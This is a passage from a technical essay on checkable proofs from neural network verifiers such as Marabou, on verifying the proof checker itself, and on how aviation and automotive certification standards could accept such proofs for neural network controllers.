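Isac and colleagues tested proof production in Marabou on 180 questions about the ACAS Xu networks. Marabou reported that the property held in 113 cases and produced about 1.46 million branches of proof. Writing down the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. Checking them took less time than finding them, but the paper is unclear on whether it took about a third or two thirds as long.

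The checker accepted the entire proof for 97 of the 113 questions. In the other 16, 77 branches failed the check, about one in 19,000, probably because of rounding errors in Marabou. Isac and colleagues passed these branches to cvc5, a general logic solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed each one in under 20 seconds. Marabou had therefore reached the right verdicts, although some of its proofs were wrong. The experiment suggests using a fast verifier for most of the problem and cvc5, which would be far too slow for all of it, for the few branches where the verifier's arithmetic fails.

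The 5.7% may understate the overhead of producing a checkable verdict. Isac and colleagues had to switch off some of Marabou's bound-tightening techniques because they could not yet produce proofs. Marabou also simplifies each question before the proof starts, and the proof doesn't cover that step. The method handles only piecewise-linear activations, so it can't verify controllers that use sigmoid or tanh.

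Proof size is a bigger concern for hard questions. Isac and colleagues report size in branches rather than bytes, with an average of about 13,000 branches per question. If each branch had a list of 300 eight-byte numbers, roughly one for each ReLU, the lists would take about 30 megabytes per question. That is manageable, but the longest stability check by Zhou and colleagues had more than a billion subproblems, so a similar proof for it would be tens of thousands of times as long. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies ways to shrink the proofs, though some fault-free networks may not have a short one.

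Both competition reports call requiring proofs of this kind "a longer term goal". Ladner and colleagues cite related work by NeuralSAT's developers, among others. The tools that scale best do not yet produce checkable proofs, but this matters less for controllers than for image classifiers, since Marabou, which does, performs almost as well as α,β-CROWN on networks the size of ACAS Xu.

### Checking the checker

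The first checker was a C++ program whose arithmetic could still be imprecise. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents Imarabou, a rewrite of that checker that uses exact arithmetic. It is written in Imandra, a system for both running programs and proving theorems about them. The paper proves in Imandra that if the checker accepts a list of multipliers, the linear constraints have no solution.

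That covers only the core of the checker. Desmartin and colleagues also proved some facts about how it handles splits and deduced bounds, but they leave the proof of the complete program to future work. The new checker handles large proofs less well than the C++ one, which they consider an expected trade-off for reliability. Even so, a small checker is easier to prove correct than a verifier like Marabou, whose direct verification they call "close to infeasible".

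### What closed-loop tools offer

None of the four tools in the 2026 closed-loop competition seems to output a proof that a separate program can check. JuliaReach's Taylor-model libraries and Flow*, the tool behind Verisig, offer partial protection by using interval arithmetic, which can account for rounding errors in computing the plant's motion. That doesn't automatically cover a network that runs in different arithmetic on the real machine.

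A checkable closed-loop proof looks feasible in principle. A Taylor-model tool computes a candidate range for each control period and then confirms it, so it could instead output the ranges for a checker to confirm. The checker would also need a proof of the network's bounds for every period and every piece of the starting set.

Contracts are closer to this goal because they separate the physics from the network. KeYmaera X, which can check the physics, has a small trusted core, and Marabou can produce a proof for the network. The two are not yet connected. In the vancomycin example, the truth of Marabou's verdict is an assumption in the theorem prover. Daggitt and colleagues have connected their language, Vehicle, to Imandra, the system in which Imarabou runs, so one could in principle replace the assumption with a checked proof. VerSAILLE uses nnenum, one of the tools that gave wrong results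 in 2026. Its aircraft proofs used an earlier version and different questions, so the wrong results don't show that these proofs are wrong, but an independent check would make them more convincing.

### What certification asks for

Before an aircraft enters service, an authority such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has to accept that its design is safe. A theorem is only part of what the authority needs. For a cruise controller with a contract, the case might consist of:

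- A requirement. The car must never hit the one in front, so the network must never output a forbidden command in any state covered by the contract.
- Evidence. A verifier reports that this holds for a particular version of the network.
- A qualified tool. The engineers show why anyone should believe that verifier.
- A safety argument. They explain why the contract is enough, why the assumed braking strength is realistic, and why the network in the car behaves like the one they analysed.

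DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, was written for programs whose code people can read. Under it, engineers trace code to requirements and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement, and one test run executes almost every line of a network's code, whatever the weights are. A proof about all inputs could therefore provide evidence that these checks can't provide for a network.

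DO-333, a supplement from 2011, allows formal analysis to replace some reviews and tests. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, and the applicant must justify that the method is sound and that its assumptions are reasonable. If the analysis concerns a model or the source code, the applicant must also show that the result also holds for the program that runs on the aircraft. The controller M would fail this last requirement, because its exact version halves the state and its 32-bit version does nothing. Some tests on the real computer are always necessary.

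### Qualifying the verifier

DO-330, also from 2011, covers the tools. A tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output by other means. There are five levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A compiler or code generator can introduce an error into the aircraft's software, but a verifier can only fail to find one, so verifiers fall under the two least strict levels. TQL-5 is the usual level, but TQL-4 applies to the two most critical classes of software if the verifier's result also justifies leaving out other work, such as further tests.

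Qualification covers how a tool was specified and tested, as well as its results. Vibecheck, the verifier written with an AI programming assistant, settled 3,108 questions in the 2026 competition without a recorded error. This result doesn't replace a specification of what the tool should do or a record of systematic tests against that specification. NeuralSAT's count rose with no change to its code, which shows why an authority might want more than a good score.

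A proof checker could make this much easier. DO-330 is concerned with output that nobody checks, so qualifying the small checker should be enough if it examines every proof. The verifier could then change every week, and it wouldn't matter who or what wrote it. An authority would still have to accept this reading of DO-330, and someone would have to finish certifying the checker.

### Standards for machine learning

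The existing standards contain nothing specific to training data or learned weights. A joint group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been writing a process standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324. It was still a draft in 2025, so engineers could not yet rely on it to get a system approved.

The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not systems that act without human oversight. Like EASA's earlier guidance, it relies on "learning assurance", which extends from the choice of training data to the network's final implementation. Among other things, applicants should show that the trained network's properties still hold after it is converted into the version that runs on the aircraft. Formal methods are one possible way to provide evidence. In November 2025,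 EASA published its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation.

ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, has a similar rule for tools. Car makers must assess whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error or leave one undetected, and how likely another step is to catch the fault. If that is very likely, the tool needs no qualification. A proof checker is such a step, so the argument for using one may be even simpler for cars than for aircraft. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and calls for a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the AI system is safe enough. A verifier's verdict is not sufficient by itself under either document.

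### An industrial case that comes close

There seems to be no public case in which an authority approved a neural network controller based on a formal proof. The ACAS Xu networks, which much of this research uses, are an early prototype.

The closest case comes from Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems. In April 2023, it published a report with EASA on how formal methods could support learning assurance. It also contributed a benchmark to VNN-COMP, which it said was meant to give researchers a realistic example from future avionics. The benchmark contains three convolutional networks that estimate how much longer a mechanical part, such as a bearing, will last. The networks have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters and take 400 to 800 inputs from a window of recent sensor measurements.

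The benchmark has three kinds of properties, and each could serve as a requirement:

- Robustness: the estimate stays within limits when between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5 to 40%.
- Monotonicity: the estimate moves in the right direction when inputs shift by 5 to 20%.
- If-then: when certain inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate lies in an expected range.

The robustness and monotonicity properties apply only around points picked at random from a test dataset, so proving them for 60 points would leave the rest of the operating range unverified. The networks also don't control anything. Their estimates are used mainly to plan maintenance, where a mechanic can still inspect the part, although Collins mentions that they could also inform pilots during a flight. To certify a controller, the authority would also need evidence about the closed loop.
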